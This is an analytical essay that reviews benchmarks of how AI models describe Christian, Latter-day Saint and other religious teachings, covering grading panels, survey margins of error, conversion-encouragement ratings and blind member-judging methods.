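Four of the seven questions, including "Does God exist?", ask what is true rather than what Christians teach. "What is the gospel?" comes closest to asking for an account of Christian teaching, and it had the highest average, at 66, while the others averaged between 53 and 57. Graham suggests that the web has plenty of good text about the gospel. Models could also give the answer the graders wanted without taking a side, which may have helped.

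Llama's 26 for "Does God exist?" was the lowest score in the test. Most of its responses called the question deeply personal and said there was no definitive answer. These responses are evasive, but they don't misstate Christian teaching. The Catholic Faithfulness Index had the same scoring problem when it deducted points for neutrality.

DeepSeek had the highest score on the resurrection, even though the passages Graham quotes from it are worded as reports: Jesus rose "according to the teachings of Christianity", and believers consider this a fact. So the graders did not simply reward assertion. DeepSeek also said that many scholars consider the resurrection highly probable. A tester should check this claim about scholars separately, because many of them would say that historical methods can't settle the matter.

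Some low scores do reflect mistakes that an ordinary fact-check would have caught. Llama told users that scholars were still debating whether Jesus existed, when nearly all historians accept that he did. Its answers on suffering mixed Christian arguments with karma.

Other answers lost marks for what Graham calls the "all sides" approach, which gives roughly equal space to several traditions. In his example, GPT-4o answers "Who is Jesus?" by saying that Christians believe he is fully divine and fully human and that his death was a sacrifice for sin. It then gives Muslim, historical, Jewish and non-religious views. The Christian part is accurate, but GPT-4o scored 63 on this question, just under the Nicene threshold.

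Graham complains that such answers make Christianity look like one option among many and are less likely to lead anyone to faith. His headline results sort the platforms by whether they guide readers towards Christianity or away from it, which is a judgement about persuasion. The sorting also isn't very stable. Graham's report puts two platforms in the "towards" group, three in "away" and two in "all sides", while slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark IF20 Presentation* (2026) put two in "towards", two in "away" and three in "all sides".

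Graham also has an argument that doesn't depend on winning converts. He argues that someone who asks "What is the gospel?" is asking about one religion, and that a good answer presents that religion as well as possible. He wants models to answer from "the consensus of its adherents" and then offer another tradition's perspective. Every religion would get the same treatment, so Muslims asking about the Qur'an would benefit as much as Christians asking about the gospel. Users would get fuller answers, and companies would have less reason to fear accusations of favouritism.

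This is a good rule for questions that clearly belong to one religion. It is much harder to apply to "Who is Jesus?", because Muslims also have a consensus about Jesus, whom they regard as a prophet. "Does God exist?" belongs to no particular religion. In both cases the model would have to guess the user's religion or choose one for them.

The benchmark also doesn't measure the consensus of adherents, which would require a survey. As the polls on the Eucharist showed, what members say can be very different from what their teachers would mark correct. Graham himself warns that language models "mistake the common for the true", and notes that most people were once wrong about slavery. He can still appeal to consensus if it determines what a tradition teaches but not whether the teaching is true. But then a model should report the teaching rather than assert that it is true, and the only fair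 complaint about an accurate "all sides" answer is that it leaves less room for the Christian part.

### Does tuning explain the differences?

Graham's team expected the platforms to give similar answers because they use similar technology, training text and chips. Instead, the overall scores ranged from 40 to 64. Graham concluded that the companies' tuning and their preferences for certain sources caused the differences, and he writes that no other theory explains them.

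There are other possible explanations. Perplexity searches the web and passes each question to whichever model suits it, while Grok often cites posts on X and Reddit, so the platforms use different material. Llama's responses were about a third as long as the others', which left less room for doctrine regardless of Meta's views on religion. Companies also choose their own training text and rarely publish it.

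The evidence about DeepSeek is particularly weak. According to an endnote in the web version, The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, the model tested was DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B, a small model that combines work by DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Alibaba. The technical papers that Graham cites on tuning describe DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which his team didn't test. He suggests that DeepSeek did well because people interfered less with its religious answers, but he writes in his glossary that people curated 1.5 million examples for tuning DeepSeek-V2. He wonders whether Chinese censorship explains why DeepSeek did worse on some questions. One of his examples is "Does God exist?", on which DeepSeek had the second-highest score of the seven.

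Graham also treats repeated sentences as a sign of human interference. Claude, for example, began most of its answers to "Who is Jesus?" with the same sentence, calling him a central figure in Christianity. But a language model builds its answers from likely next words, so it often starts the same way when asked the same question repeatedly. Tuning can make answers more uniform, but a sentence can recur without anyone having written it for the model.

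According to the later slides, 32 of 36 types of alignment process involve human input or judgement. That count includes general safety measures, such as release reviews and attempts to trick a model into bad behaviour, and it doesn't show that any of these processes changed an answer about Jesus.

Tuning may still explain part of the spread, since a company that wants to offend no one would probably reward "all sides" answers. Alibaba and Meta release untuned versions of many of their models, so the graders could score answers from before and after tuning without knowing which were which.

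Scoring answers to prompts that name a tradition would also help. Graham says that every platform can score 100 if the user asks for a response consistent with the Nicene Creed and a particular tradition, and he gives this as his reason for leaving such prompts out of the test. If he is right, the models can all state the teaching, and their scores differ only because of what they say by default. That would be a more interesting result than the ranking, but it needs scores to support it.

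### Seven churches' documents

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) started from written sources instead of a panel. It covers eight traditions and tests whether AI advice upholds the user's professed faith, rather than how AI describes religious teachings. But anyone testing those descriptions would have the same difficulty finding a Protestant standard.

In their first attempt, they wrote 100 scenarios for six Protestant families and gave the models a single guide to good Protestant counsel. Model judges scored the advice from −1, for advice that runs against the user's tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise member of it would endorse. The average was +0.79 for Lutheran scenarios and +0.32 for Methodist ones. This gap of 0.47 is about twice the 0.23 gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the eight traditions when each had its own guide.

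Kadous and colleagues concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and dropped these scenarios from the scoring. The Methodist scenarios may have been harder, but a single Protestant average would have been misleading either way. The Gospel Coalition's benchmark could have the same flaw without anyone noticing, because no Methodist panel marked the same answers.

Their second attempt was to measure how much Protestants disagree. They wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions and had a language model answer each one seven times, each time using only the texts that one tradition considers authoritative.

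| Tradition | Documents |
|---|---|
| Lutheran | Book of Concord |
| Reformed | Westminster Standards, Three Forms of Unity |
| Anglican | Thirty-Nine Articles |
| Baptist | Baptist Faith and Message |
| Methodist | Articles of Religion, Wesley's Standard Sermons |
| Pentecostal | Classical statements of fundamental truths |
| Anabaptist | Schleitheim and Dordrecht confessions, 1995 Mennonite confession |

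Two models then compared the seven answers without knowing which tradition each came from, and a third settled their disagreements. All seven answers gave the same concrete advice on 78 percent of the questions. On 6 percent they differed only in emphasis, and on 16 percent they differed in substance. The differences in substance were mainly about the use of force, oaths, and rules about the body, the calendar, money and the household.

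The final Protestant test uses 36 of the 39 questions on which the advice was the same. Kadous and colleagues dropped one because none of the seven traditions addressed it, and two because reviewers thought mainline and evangelical Protestants would answer differently. Without those three, agreement falls to 72 percent. The 50 questions are not a random sample of what Protestants ask their pastors, but even if they were, the margin of error would be about 11 points.

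A more serious problem, which the team acknowledges, is that one family of models wrote all seven sets of answers and also compared them. A model's usual way of giving advice may show through whether it is working from Wesley's sermons or the Westminster Standards, and a comparison model from the same family may miss differences that a Methodist would notice. Hiding the names of the traditions doesn't help with either problem. The team could check the 78 percent figure by asking theologians from each tradition to answer some of the questions.

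The choice of documents also favours older positions. Most of the Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican and Methodist texts date from the sixteenth to the eighteenth centuries, and churches that still honour them have since come to disagree. The Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod and the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America both accept the Book of Concord, but only the second ordains women. The United Methodist Church lifted its ban on gay clergy in 2024, which a model could not learn from Wesley's sermons. Kadous and colleagues noted such splits within traditions but did not resolve them.

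The team compared its 36 questions with the National Association of Evangelicals' Statement of Faith and the Lausanne Covenant to check whether the questions represented Protestants in general. Both documents are evangelical, and the team's expert reviewer, the philosopher Alexander Arnold, pointed out that mainline Protestants would not accept them as representative. Arnold is also one of the paper's authors, and he had not finished his review when the paper came out.

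### What is lost when only agreement counts

Scoring only the questions on which Protestants agree avoids penalising a model for siding with one church, but it leaves out the teachings that distinguish Baptists from Anglicans.

Protestants disagree about oaths, for example. The Schleitheim Confession, which Swiss Anabaptists adopted in 1527, forbids them, while the Thirty-Nine Articles allow a Christian to swear when a magistrate requires it. If a model told a Mennonite called to testify that Christians may swear an oath, it would be giving Anglican advice. It could do the same on every disputed question and still get full marks on the 36 that count. The test therefore can't detect a tilt toward majority Protestant views, which is most likely to appear on the disputed questions.

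Kadous and colleagues describe the Protestant score as an upper bound on how well a model serves any particular Protestant. If a model gives good advice on 90 percent of the questions where Protestants broadly agree, but on only half of the 16 percent where they differ in substance, it serves a given Protestant well about 84 percent of the time (0.84 × 90 + 0.16 × 50), which is below 90. The bound holds only if models do no better on disputed questions than on shared ones, which is likely but untested here.

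The agreement figure also applies to advice, not doctrine. Lutherans baptise infants and Baptists don't, and they disagree about whether Christ's body is present in Communion. A Lutheran pastor and a Baptist pastor can still give a grieving parishioner the same advice. Questions about doctrine would almost certainly show less agreement, so a tester shouldn't assume that 78 percent of what a model says about "Protestant teaching" can be checked against a common standard.

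However, disputed questions are easier to handle in accounts of religious teaching than in counsel. An adviser eventually has to recommend something to the Mennonite witness, but a model describing Protestant teaching can say that Anabaptists have traditionally refused oaths while Anglicans allow them, and a tester can check both claims against the relevant confessions. The disputed questions that Kadous and colleagues left out would therefore make good test items for accounts, provided the marking guide gives credit for naming the disagreement.

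### Grading doctrines by rank, or by what Christians share

FMG-Bench comes closer to testing accounts of religious teachings, because many of its 120 scenarios involve questions about what Christians or a particular church believe. *When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) bases the benchmark on "theological triage", a scheme that the Southern Baptist theologian Albert Mohler popularised in 2004. In this scheme, Christians must accept primary doctrines, such as the Trinity and the resurrection. Secondary doctrines, such as those on baptism and church government, divide denominations, and believers can differ freely on tertiary ones, such as the details of the end times. Chao added a fourth category for pastoral situations such as abuse or grief.

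The ranks affect the maximum score. An answer that denies a primary doctrine can get at most 49 out of 100, one that misrepresents a named tradition on a secondary doctrine at most 74, and one that overstates certainty on a tertiary matter at most 84.

Chao calls the benchmark "Protestant-designed" and recognises that Catholics and Orthodox Christians would not call the sacraments secondary. When a scenario concerns Catholic teaching, the marking guide penalises a model for presenting a defined dogma, such as apostolic succession, as a private opinion. This is a useful test of whether models soften doctrine. But the doctrine remains secondary, so the penalty is lighter than for denying the Trinity. Chao also argues that his ranks match Catholic ones, with defined dogmas at the top. By that reasoning, apostolic succession should be primary for Catholics, and an answer that gets it wrong should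 score no higher than 49.

Chao's results are relevant to the dispute over "all sides" answers. He tested 14 models without guidance and under three sets of instructions, one of which asked them to compare Christian perspectives. He concludes that comparison helps on secondary doctrines, where the models scored 90.9 when asked to compare and 88.7 without guidance. But they scored slightly higher under the other two sets of instructions, at 91.4 and 91.8. On primary doctrines, they scored 84.8 when asked to compare, more than three points lower than under either of the other two sets. This is partly because the marking guide counts comparison as a fault on primary doctrines.

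These scores came from three AI models used as judges. Chao also had GPT-5.4 play reviewers from five traditions, from Southern Baptist to Eastern Orthodox, and the scores it gave in those roles were about nine points lower on average. Chao describes this exercise as preliminary, and a model's role-play can't show what believers from those traditions would think. He plans to recruit three to five ministers, theologians or chaplains from evangelical, Catholic and mainline backgrounds.

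Gloo, the technology company behind Barna's polling on AI, chose a standard meant to avoid denominational disputes. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) draws this standard from scripture, the historic creeds and shared moral teaching. According to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025), the company worked with the Bible ministry Biblica and a review panel that included theologians, pastors and psychologists. The panel reviewed the questions, but AI models acting as Christian experts scored the answers.

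The benchmark has 807 questions on seven areas of life, including health, money and faith. Skytland and colleagues scored 20 models against a general standard of wellbeing and against the Christian one. The average score was 78 on the general standard and 61 on the Christian one. In the area of faith, the averages were 79 and 48. The researchers attribute the gap to "Procedural Secularism", meaning that models avoid theological commitments and emphasise personal autonomy and therapeutic language.

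The comparison used the same questions and scoring method for both standards, so the 17-point drop comes from changing the definition of a good answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user who is struggling to forgive a friend, and who hasn't mentioned religion, is advised to keep a journal and talk to a therapist. The Christian standard gives this advice a low score because it doesn't mention God, scripture or reconciliation. That may be a fair criticism of advice to a Christian, but it isn't evidence that the model would misdescribe Christian teaching on forgiveness. Skytland and colleagues found that factual scores stayed high, and that models could produce explicitly Christian answers when asked.

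Small differences between models mean little on this benchmark. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) compares December and June scores for five models. Qwen 3 235B fell from 70 to 65 on the Christian standard although its publicly available weights are fixed, so the change probably came from the testing. Gloo also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells AI tools to religious organisations and, according to Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026), wants to influence how developers train and deploy models in religious settings.

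### Who should sit on the panel

Changing one member of a panel can change whether a model passes, even if every member grades carefully and fairly. Suppose seven Reformed and Methodist scholars grade an answer about salvation, and each Reformed scholar gives it 60 while each Methodist gives it 80. The average is 62.9 with one Methodist on the panel, which is below the Gospel Coalition's Nicene threshold, and 65.7 with two, which is above it.

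A representative panel could represent either adherents or traditions. If seats were allocated by number of adherents worldwide, Pentecostals would have several and Anabaptists probably none, so nobody on the panel would be likely to object when a model gave the majority view on oaths. If every tradition had one seat, a few million Anabaptists would count as much as all the world's Baptists. Either rule is defensible, as long as testers fix it in advance.

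They should also publish each grader's marks and tradition. Readers could then recalculate the average with different weights, or leave out one grader at a time, to see whether the ranking of models depends on the makeup of the panel.

Who picks the graders also matters. The Gospel Coalition and Gloo each chose their own experts, and FaithfulBench's Protestant reviewer is one of its authors. Denominations could nominate reviewers instead, but church leaders may choose people who favour the official position over what most of their clergy preach.

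Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by not calculating a single Protestant score. They can ask the AI what Lutherans, Methodists or Pentecostals teach, have members of each tradition check the relevant answer against their church's documents, and report the results separately. For a default question such as "What do Protestants teach about baptism?", the panel then only has to decide whether the account mentions the main positions and attributes them to the right churches, which a Baptist and a Lutheran can agree on even if they disagree about baptism.

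## Latter-day Saints and other small communities

A tester can check an account of Lutheran teaching against a published confession and find plenty of pastors to review it. Both are harder for a community that makes up one or two percent of a population. Surveys include few of its members, and outsiders write much of the online material about it. Other members of the larger religion it claims to belong to may also reject that claim.

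The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which many people call the Mormon church, has all these difficulties. Joseph Smith founded it in New York State in 1830. Its members accept the Bible and the Book of Mormon, which Smith said he translated from ancient gold plates, and they believe that living prophets still receive revelation. Unlike most communities of its size, the church has a large university whose researchers study how AI describes religion.

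### How little 100 respondents can settle

About 2 percent of US adults are Latter-day Saints and about 1 percent are Jehovah's Witnesses. A representative poll of 1,125 Americans, the size Wingate and colleagues used in their study of omission, would include about 22 Latter-day Saints and 11 Jehovah's Witnesses.

For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the 95 percent confidence level is:

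margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of respondents who give a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is 0.5. With 100 respondents, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.098, or 9.8 percentage points. If 55 of 100 Latter-day Saints agree with a statement, the true figure could be anywhere from about 45 to 65 percent, which is too wide a range to show whether "most Latter-day Saints" agree. At least 60 of the 100 would have to agree to confirm that claim, and no more than 40 to refute it.

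| Respondents from the group | Margin of error at 50% | National sample needed if the group is 2% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20.9 points | 1,100 |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5,000 |
| 384 | 5.0 points | 19,200 |
| 1,067 | 3.0 points | 53,350 |

Actual margins of error are usually wider, because pollsters weight some respondents more heavily to make the sample match the population. If weighting raises the variance by half, the margin for 100 people grows from 9.8 to 12 percentage points.

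Differences inside the group are even harder to measure. If 50 of the 100 attend services every week and 50 don't, the two halves would have to differ by about 20 points before the tester could rule out chance. Hu and colleagues found that models had particular trouble telling devout members of a religion from lapsed ones. An ordinary survey can rarely show whether an account of a small community gets this distinction right.

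A tester can pool several years of surveys or pay a pollster to find more members. Recruiting through congregations is cheaper but misses people who have stopped attending. The choice of whom to count can matter more than the margin of error. In Chile's 2002 census, about 104,000 people identified as Latter-day Saints, roughly a fifth of the number in the Church's records. A survey of people who identify as members could give quite different results from a survey of everyone in those records.

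### Text by members and text about them

Language models learn from whatever text is plentiful, and critics and former members wrote much of the text about some small communities. Gong (2025), one of the Church's twelve apostles, proposed in a speech in Rome, *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that models should be "resistant to deluge". He meant that they should distinguish what a faith says from what others say about it, even when online discussion outweighs official material.

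David Wingate, the computer scientist who leads the consortium's academic work, thinks this explains why models discourage people from becoming Jehovah's Witnesses. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, he recalled that early models were antisemitic and hostile to Muslims, and that companies noticed and largely fixed the problem. He guesses that nobody did the same for Jehovah's Witnesses, so the negative commentary in the training text still shows. He suspects that atheists face a similar problem.

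Critical accounts of a religious community can be accurate, and former members may know its rules better than a scholar does. In one of the answers published with *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user that Jehovah's Witnesses had a history of failed end-of-the-world predictions for 1914, 1925 and 1975. The dates are real, but the description is imprecise. The group's president had predicted that Abraham and other biblical figures would return to life in 1925. Its publications encouraged high expectations for 1975 without stating flatly that the end would come. A tester should mark the claim down for this imprecision, not because it comes from critics.

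A tester can usefully sort an account's claims into the community's teaching, its history and criticism. The Church teaches that the Book of Mormon records the history of real peoples in the ancient Americas. Archaeologists outside the Church have found no evidence of those peoples. An account can include both statements if it attributes each to the right side. The two sides agree on some awkward facts. For example, the Church's own essay on early plural marriage cites estimates that Joseph Smith married between 30 and 40 women, so a tester can check that number without a hostile source.

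Gong wants models to reflect a faith's "self-descriptions and authorized sources" and to show doctoral-level expertise in history. Those standards will sometimes conflict, as they do over the Book of Mormon. He writes that, in principle, groups should decide for themselves what an accurate and respectful portrayal is. But he allows exceptions, such as people who harm children, whose portrayal may be more accurate and less respectful than they would like.

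Wingate takes a similar view of Scientology in the Sinai and Synapses interview. He hopes a model would present it from its own perspective while acknowledging that some people consider it a cult. That rule is workable as long as "from its own perspective" applies only to the part of the answer that reports teaching. When a user asks about a group's history, a model should not omit a documented controversy because the group wants it left out.

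### Whether the group belongs to the larger religion

Gong calls his church "a worldwide Christian faith". Many other Christians disagree, mainly because Latter-day Saints believe that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are separate beings, rather than one God in three persons, as in the Nicene Creed. They also object to the church's use of scripture beyond the Bible. The Vatican ruled in 2001 that Latter-day Saint baptism is not valid, so the Catholic Church baptises Latter-day Saints who convert.

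Researchers disagree about how to classify Latter-day Saints. The Pew Research Center counts them as Christians. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, most of whose authors work at the Church's own Brigham Young University (BYU), has a "Christian" category for Catholics and two kinds of Protestants. It lists Latter-day Saints under "minority religions", along with Bahá'ís and Jehovah's Witnesses. The label was probably chosen for convenience, but a model trained on such tables could wrongly treat Latter-day Saints as non-Christian.

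The dispute over whether Ahmadis are Muslims has legal consequences in Pakistan. A 1974 constitutional amendment classified them as non-Muslims, and a 1984 ordinance made it a crime for them to call themselves Muslims. Most Muslims hold that Muhammad was the last prophet. The main Ahmadi community holds that he was the last to bring a new law, and that its founder, Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, was a prophet subordinate to him. The smaller Lahore branch considers Ghulam Ahmad a reformer, not a prophet. An AI account that gives a single Ahmadi view of his status therefore misdescribes one of the branches, so a tester needs documents from both.

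A tester can check whether an AI account of a disputed religious identity attributes each view to the people who hold it. A survey or an encyclopedia can't confirm that Latter-day Saints are Christians or that Ahmadis are Muslims, because the disagreement is over who has the right to decide who counts as a Christian or a Muslim. "Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, while most Muslim authorities and Pakistani law reject this" passes the test, but an account fails if it simply states that Ahmadis are Muslims or that they are not.

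The default answer about the larger religion deserves the same attention. If a user asks what Christians believe about God and the model replies that all Christians believe in the Trinity, it excludes Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses without mentioning them. Similarly, a model excludes Ahmadis if it says that all Muslims regard Muhammad as the final prophet in the usual sense. Changing "all" to "most" or "nearly all" would fix both answers.

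Surveys can't reveal this error because Latter-day Saints are such a small share of Christians. They are about 2 percent of US adults, while Christians are a little over 60 percent, so about one American Christian in 30 is a Latter-day Saint. Even if every Latter-day Saint rejected a doctrine that every other Christian accepted, about 97 percent of American Christians would still accept it. An AI account that ignored Latter-day Saints would therefore still look very accurate by any measure of its distance from the survey results.

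### An exam on Latter-day Saint history and doctrine

The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, or CEFE-AI, consists of researchers from BYU, Baylor University (Baptist), the University of Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva University (Jewish). It has put about 1,300 questions on Latter-day Saint history and doctrine to successive AI models. In slides prepared in June 2026 for an interfaith forum, CEFE-AI reported that models "don't monotonically improve in their knowledge of religion", meaning that a newer version sometimes does worse than the one before it.

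The slides give no percentages in their text and don't identify who wrote the questions or whether the correct answers come from Church publications, historians or both. The source of the answers matters more for some questions than for others. Any competent source will give the year the Church's pioneers reached Utah, but historians, present leaders and earlier leaders have given different explanations for why the Church barred Black men from its priesthood until 1978.

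The fullest description of the results comes from the Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper that the Church owns. It reports that new versions of Claude and Grok seem to "backslide at first", showing less knowledge of different religions than the versions they replaced. An unnamed researcher told the newspaper that the effect was significant, and the article describes the finding as not yet published. The three consortium papers that BYU lists so far cover religious bias and the exclusion of religious topics, not the accuracy test.

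The exam is long enough to detect fairly small changes. If a model gets 80 percent of 1,300 questions right, the margin of error from the choice of questions is 2.2 points. A drop of more than about three points between versions is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of questions, and even a smaller drop might be meaningful because both versions answer the same questions. But without published scores, nobody outside the consortium can tell how many points the models lost.

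A real drop could have causes other than lost knowledge. A new version may refuse more questions, or its default settings may give it less time to reason. Companies also use the same family name for models of different sizes. To separate these causes, the consortium could count refusals separately from wrong answers and rerun the old and new versions on the same day with the same settings.

The consortium's wider test gives some reason to think the settings played a part. *Schooling AI on Faith* (2026), an article in BYU's alumni magazine, *Y Magazine*, describes the test, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of religions. Accuracy varied greatly between models and versions, and also with how the researchers reached the model, since AI websites did better than apps. Newer and larger models were generally more accurate. This fits with the backsliding if accuracy drops in new versions and later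 ones more than make up the loss, but the article gives no scores that would show this.

Both tests come closer to assessing accounts of religious teaching than most of the consortium's work does. But choosing the right answer from a list is easier than stating it unaided, as GPT-4o's results on Islamic law suggested. A single score for history and doctrine could also hide a weakness in one of them. A comparison between religions would be fair only if the exams were equally difficult, which is hard to ensure when one community has 1,300 questions and another has a handful.

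The consortium is trying to even this out. According to the Deseret News, it is asking leaders of different religions which questions and answers they want AI to get right, and which misconceptions they are tired of hearing. Rabbi Daniel Feldman of Yeshiva University gave the example of the misconception that kosher food is food a rabbi has blessed. Such questions are especially useful for small communities, because a model that has learned about them mainly from outsiders should be most likely to answer these questions wrongly. But leaders may be less willing to submit questions about embarrassing episodes. Someone also has to decide whose leaders to ask, which for Ahmadis would mean choosing one of the two branches or asking both.

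The project's origins deserve the same scrutiny as those of the Catholic index, even though three of the four universities have no tie to the Church. The host of the Sinai and Synapses interview says the idea came from the Latter-day Saint church, and Gong announced the plan. The B. H. Roberts Foundation helps fund the consortium. KUER (2025), a Utah public radio station, describes it as an independent nonprofit that supports educational programmes related to the faith. The foundation's director, Josh Coates, created LDSBot, a chatbot about the Church, and co-wrote the conversion study. Members who know the tradition well are the right people to write an exam on it, but they should publish the questions, answers and sources so that historians and former members can challenge them.

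### Encouragement to convert

The consortium's conversion study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, appeared in May 2026. It measures how far models encourage people to change religion, not whether they describe any religion accurately. It pairs each of 14 categories, including atheists and agnostics, with every other in both directions, making 182 combinations. For each one, a simulated user said they had belonged to the first religion all their life, felt drawn to the second and wanted the model's thoughts. The researchers collected 3,640 answers from 20 models. GPT 5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strong discouragement) to 7 (strong encouragement), with 4 as neutral.

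Comparing how a model responds to people converting in each direction between two religions shows whether it favours one of them. If it encourages Hindus to become Catholics but discourages Catholics from becoming Hindus, it favours Catholicism over Hinduism. It treats the two alike if it urges caution on everyone.

The researchers also worked out how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained:

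| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Religion the user wanted to join | 17.9% |
| Religion the user wanted to leave | 12.3% |
| Model, regardless of religion | 14.8% |
| Differences between models in how they treat particular religions | 21.1% |
| Everything else | 34.0% |

The religions themselves account for 30.2 percent, so the models have a good deal in common. But they differ substantially in which religions they favour, so an average over 20 models is a poor guide to any one model's answers to users.

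All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. The odds that a model would support joining were 67 percent lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would support leaving were 58 percent higher. For atheism, the odds of support for leaving were 103 percent higher than for Catholicism, but the odds of support for joining were only 17 percent lower. Jehovah's Witnesses therefore stand out mainly because models were less likely to support joining them.

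Latter-day Saints fared less badly. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports that they, like atheists and agnostics, were "somewhat disfavored".

Bahá'ís, who follow a religion that began in nineteenth-century Iran, were among the most favoured groups on average, though Grok showed what the Deseret News calls a strong negative bias against them. There are probably no more Bahá'ís than Jehovah's Witnesses, so the size of a community does not explain how models treat it. On average, models were about as willing to support joining Islam as leaving it, in both the Sunni and the Shiite categories. Buddhism's average was also even, but this was because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it.

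Six people also rated a sample of 28 answers, and GPT 5.4's ratings were within a point of their consensus 88 percent of the time. But its instructions described the task as detecting bias, which may have led it to find more bias. It also rated Gemini's answers about 0.8 points more encouraging than people did. One Gemini answer told a Hindu that becoming a Bahá'í would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution", which GPT 5.4 rated 7 and the human raters 5.7 on average. These higher ratings may have slightly inflated the Bahá'í result.

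That answer also shows how encouragement can lead to a one-sided account. Bahá'ís teach that the great religions are stages of a single revelation, and they honour Krishna as one of God's messengers. Gemini presented that view as a fact about Hinduism. A Hindu might well object that their religion is complete and isn't a stage on the way to another.

An agnostic user told Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v3.1 that they felt drawn to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Claude's answer, which scored 3, listed strong community and a clear moral framework as strengths, then warned about tithing, dietary rules and the social consequences of leaving. It also advised the user to look into polygamy, Book of Mormon archaeology and the former ban on Black priests, and to talk to both devoted and former members. DeepSeek's answer, which scored 7, used a believer's voice ("we believe in continuing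 revelation") and suggested that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user to learn more.

Despite the four-point gap, both answers describe the Church's teachings and practices fairly accurately. The Church asks for tithes, restricts what members drink, and teaches continuing revelation. DeepSeek's plainest falsehood is presenting itself as a Latter-day Saint. Neither answer mentions Jesus Christ, which most Latter-day Saints would consider a glaring omission. The ratings don't reflect this omission because they measure only whether the user would feel encouraged.

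The gap is also weaker evidence about Latter-day Saints in particular than it seems, because Claude models tended to discourage conversions of every kind, while the other models tended to encourage them. To show that Claude was harder on this church, a tester would have to compare the rating of 3 with Claude's usual rating for other conversions, and then look at its answers to Latter-day Saints who wanted to leave.

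The paper leaves open whether uneven treatment of religions amounts to bias, since some religions make heavier demands or don't seek converts. But in the Sinai and Synapses interview, Wingate argues that anyone could list grievances about any religion, and that being cautious about some and encouraging about others is not defensible.

His argument is convincing where the grievances are comparable but weaker where a practice is unusual. Jehovah's Witnesses who leave may lose contact with relatives, and someone thinking of joining has good reason to want to know that. GPT 5.4 scored 2 for an answer that mentioned shunning and correctly listed the Trinity, hell and the deity of Christ among the points on which Jehovah's Witnesses differ from most Protestants. The answer was discouraging and largely accurate. A fairer test of bias would take one practice, such as cutting off people who leave,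 and check whether models mention it for every community that has it.

### Letting members judge without knowing the author

A more direct way to test an account of a small community is to show it to members without telling them who wrote it. The idea comes from the economist Bryan Caplan, who proposed an "ideological Turing test" on his blog in 2011. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. In Caplan's version, a person passes by arguing for a political view they reject and convincing its supporters that they hold it. Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals understand conservatives better than the reverse, and he suggested testing it with a chat room and a vote.

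Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, ran a religious version the same year. Christians and atheists each answered one set of questions as a Christian and another as an atheist. Readers then guessed which answers were sincere.

Both tests measure imitation, which is only part of what an account requires. DeepSeek's answer uses "we" and mentions the Holy Spirit, so it might well pass for a member's, but it contains very little doctrine. A model could also fail for irrelevant reasons, such as using too many bullet points. To test accounts of teaching, judges need to see third-person descriptions that an editor has given the same length and format.

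For a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson asked people to write as members of their own demographic group, and asked outsiders to write as if they belonged to it. They then had four language models write as members of the same groups and measured which human texts the models' answers resembled. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote. The models' answers also varied less than the members' did. One explanation Wang and her colleagues offer, which is much like Gong's worry about a deluge, is that training text seldom identifies its author, so a model can't easily separate what a group says from what others say about it.

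The study involved 3,200 participants and 16 identities, which covered race, gender, age and disability but not religion. It therefore applies to religious accounts only by analogy, and the models are now several generations old. No believers took part in Chao's exercise, in which GPT-5.4 played reviewers from five Christian traditions, so it isn't a religious version of the study. Wingate says that in the next phase of its work, CEFE-AI may examine whether an answer that purports to be Jewish is a good Jewish answer, which would be a closer equivalent.

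The design would transfer to religion with little change. Suppose a tester collects descriptions of what Latter-day Saints teach about life after death, some by members, some by well-informed outsiders and some by models. Members read them in random order and mark each one as acceptable or not. A simple score then places the model between the two groups of human writers:

score = (model's acceptance rate − outsiders' rate) ÷ (members' rate − outsiders' rate)

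If members accept 85 percent of members' descriptions, 60 percent of outsiders' and 62 percent of the model's, the model's score is (62 − 60) ÷ (85 − 60), or 0.08, on a scale where 0 is an outsider and 1 is a member. This model describes the Church much as an outsider would. The score is meaningful only if members clearly prefer their own side's descriptions. If they accept both groups' descriptions equally often, the divisor is zero and the tester should just report the three rates.

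This method suits small communities because each member can judge many descriptions. A hundred members who read 12 descriptions each provide 1,200 judgements. Those judgements aren't independent, since a strict member will reject more descriptions than others do, so the tester should calculate the margin of error by resampling both members and descriptions, not as if each judgement came from a different person. The number of descriptions matters as much as the number of judges, because four texts from a model would show little about its usual answers, however many people read them.

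The choice of judges can change the result. Active Latter-day Saints may reject a description that lapsed ones accept, and the two Ahmadi branches would each reject the other's account of the founder. Testers should therefore report each group's judgments separately. A panel of former members is also useful. If current and former members both reject a sentence, it is probably wrong. If only one group rejects it, testers should find out whether the groups disagree about the teaching or the tone.

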